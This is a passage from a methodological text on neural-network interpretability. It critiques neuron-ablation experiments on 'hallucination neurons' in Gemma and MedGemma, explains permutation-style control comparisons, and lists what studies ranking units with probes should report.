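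That ranking had an advantage, however, because the size of each shift also depends on the difference between the averages, so the neurons it places first move furthest. The shifts were also large, up to eight times the difference for the top neuron, which may push activations outside their normal range. The experiment shows that the best neurons for prediction and for control can differ, but it is weaker evidence about which neurons the model uses on ordinary text.

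Removing a whole direction in activation space avoids choosing individual neurons, but other directions may hold copies of the same information. *Refit the Probe* cautions in its subtitle that ablating a single direction is not a test of necessity. For one task, producing the full loss of accuracy at some early layers required removing several directions. An investigator can check for leftover information by training a new probe after the removal. If the new probe still predicts the property, some of the information remains.

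### Comparing with control neurons

Switching off almost any part of a network can do some damage, so an ablation needs controls. Cavus and colleagues tested the "hallucination neurons" that their probes had selected, nine in Gemma 3 4B and seven in MedGemma 4B, a medical version of the model. They either switched these neurons off or doubled their activations, and used random neurons from the same layers as controls. Each condition used 500 questions and five random seeds. The table gives the share of correct answers.

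| Condition | Gemma, trivia questions | MedGemma, biomedical questions |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 49.6% | 48.6% |
| Selected neurons off | 47.2% | 47.7% |
| Random neurons off | 48.2% | 50.4% |
| Selected neurons doubled | 49.0% | 46.7% |

Switching off the selected neurons lowered accuracy by a statistically significant amount in both models, and Cavus and colleagues conclude that these neurons have a causal effect beyond the random baseline. The controls make this conclusion less convincing. In Gemma, switching off random neurons lowered accuracy by 1.4 percentage points, more than half of the 2.4-point drop from the selected ones. In MedGemma, switching off random neurons raised accuracy by 1.8 points, twice the size of the selected neurons' effect. The significance test compared the selected neurons' effect with zero, but supporting the conclusion requires comparing it with the random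 neurons' effect.

Removing many random sets of neurons would show how much the effect varies with the choice of neurons. If the selected set has a larger effect than all m random sets, the p-value is 1/(m + 1), so the smallest possible p-value is about 17% with five random sets and about 0.5% with 200. *Refit the Probe* used 200 control directions, and the probe's direction had a larger effect than all of them.

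The direction of the effect is also hard to interpret. If the neurons caused false answers, switching them off should have made the model more accurate. The selection ignored the sign of each neuron's weight, so it may have included some neurons associated with correct answers. Cavus and colleagues point out that they did not test the models' general abilities, so the intervention may have made the models worse overall. They propose a stricter control that draws neurons from those closely correlated with the selected ones, but they did not run it.

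### What to report

A report on a unit ranking should let readers judge the probes, the inputs and any claim about what the network uses. The table lists what such a report should include and compares this with what Tuononen and colleagues reported for SNR.

| What to state | Receiver study |
|---|---|
| The property, its distribution and the source of the inputs | Range and simulator, but not the distribution |
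| The units, and where in the network the probes read them | Yes |
| The probes' design, training loss and stopping rule | Yes |
| The error of a constant prediction and of a probe on the raw input | Neither |
| The main score and the reason for choosing it, with the median and share of wins | MSE, without the median or share of wins |
| The share of error from the largest errors, next to a reference distribution | Shares only |
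| Variation across folds and seeds, and intervals for paired differences | Standard deviations across folds and seeds, but no paired intervals |
| The fewest inputs whose removal changes the order | No |
| What the influential inputs are, and the reason for any removals | Recommended as further work |
| The effect of ablation on each input, the replacement values and the results for control units | No ablation |
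| The per-input predictions for every unit | Not published |
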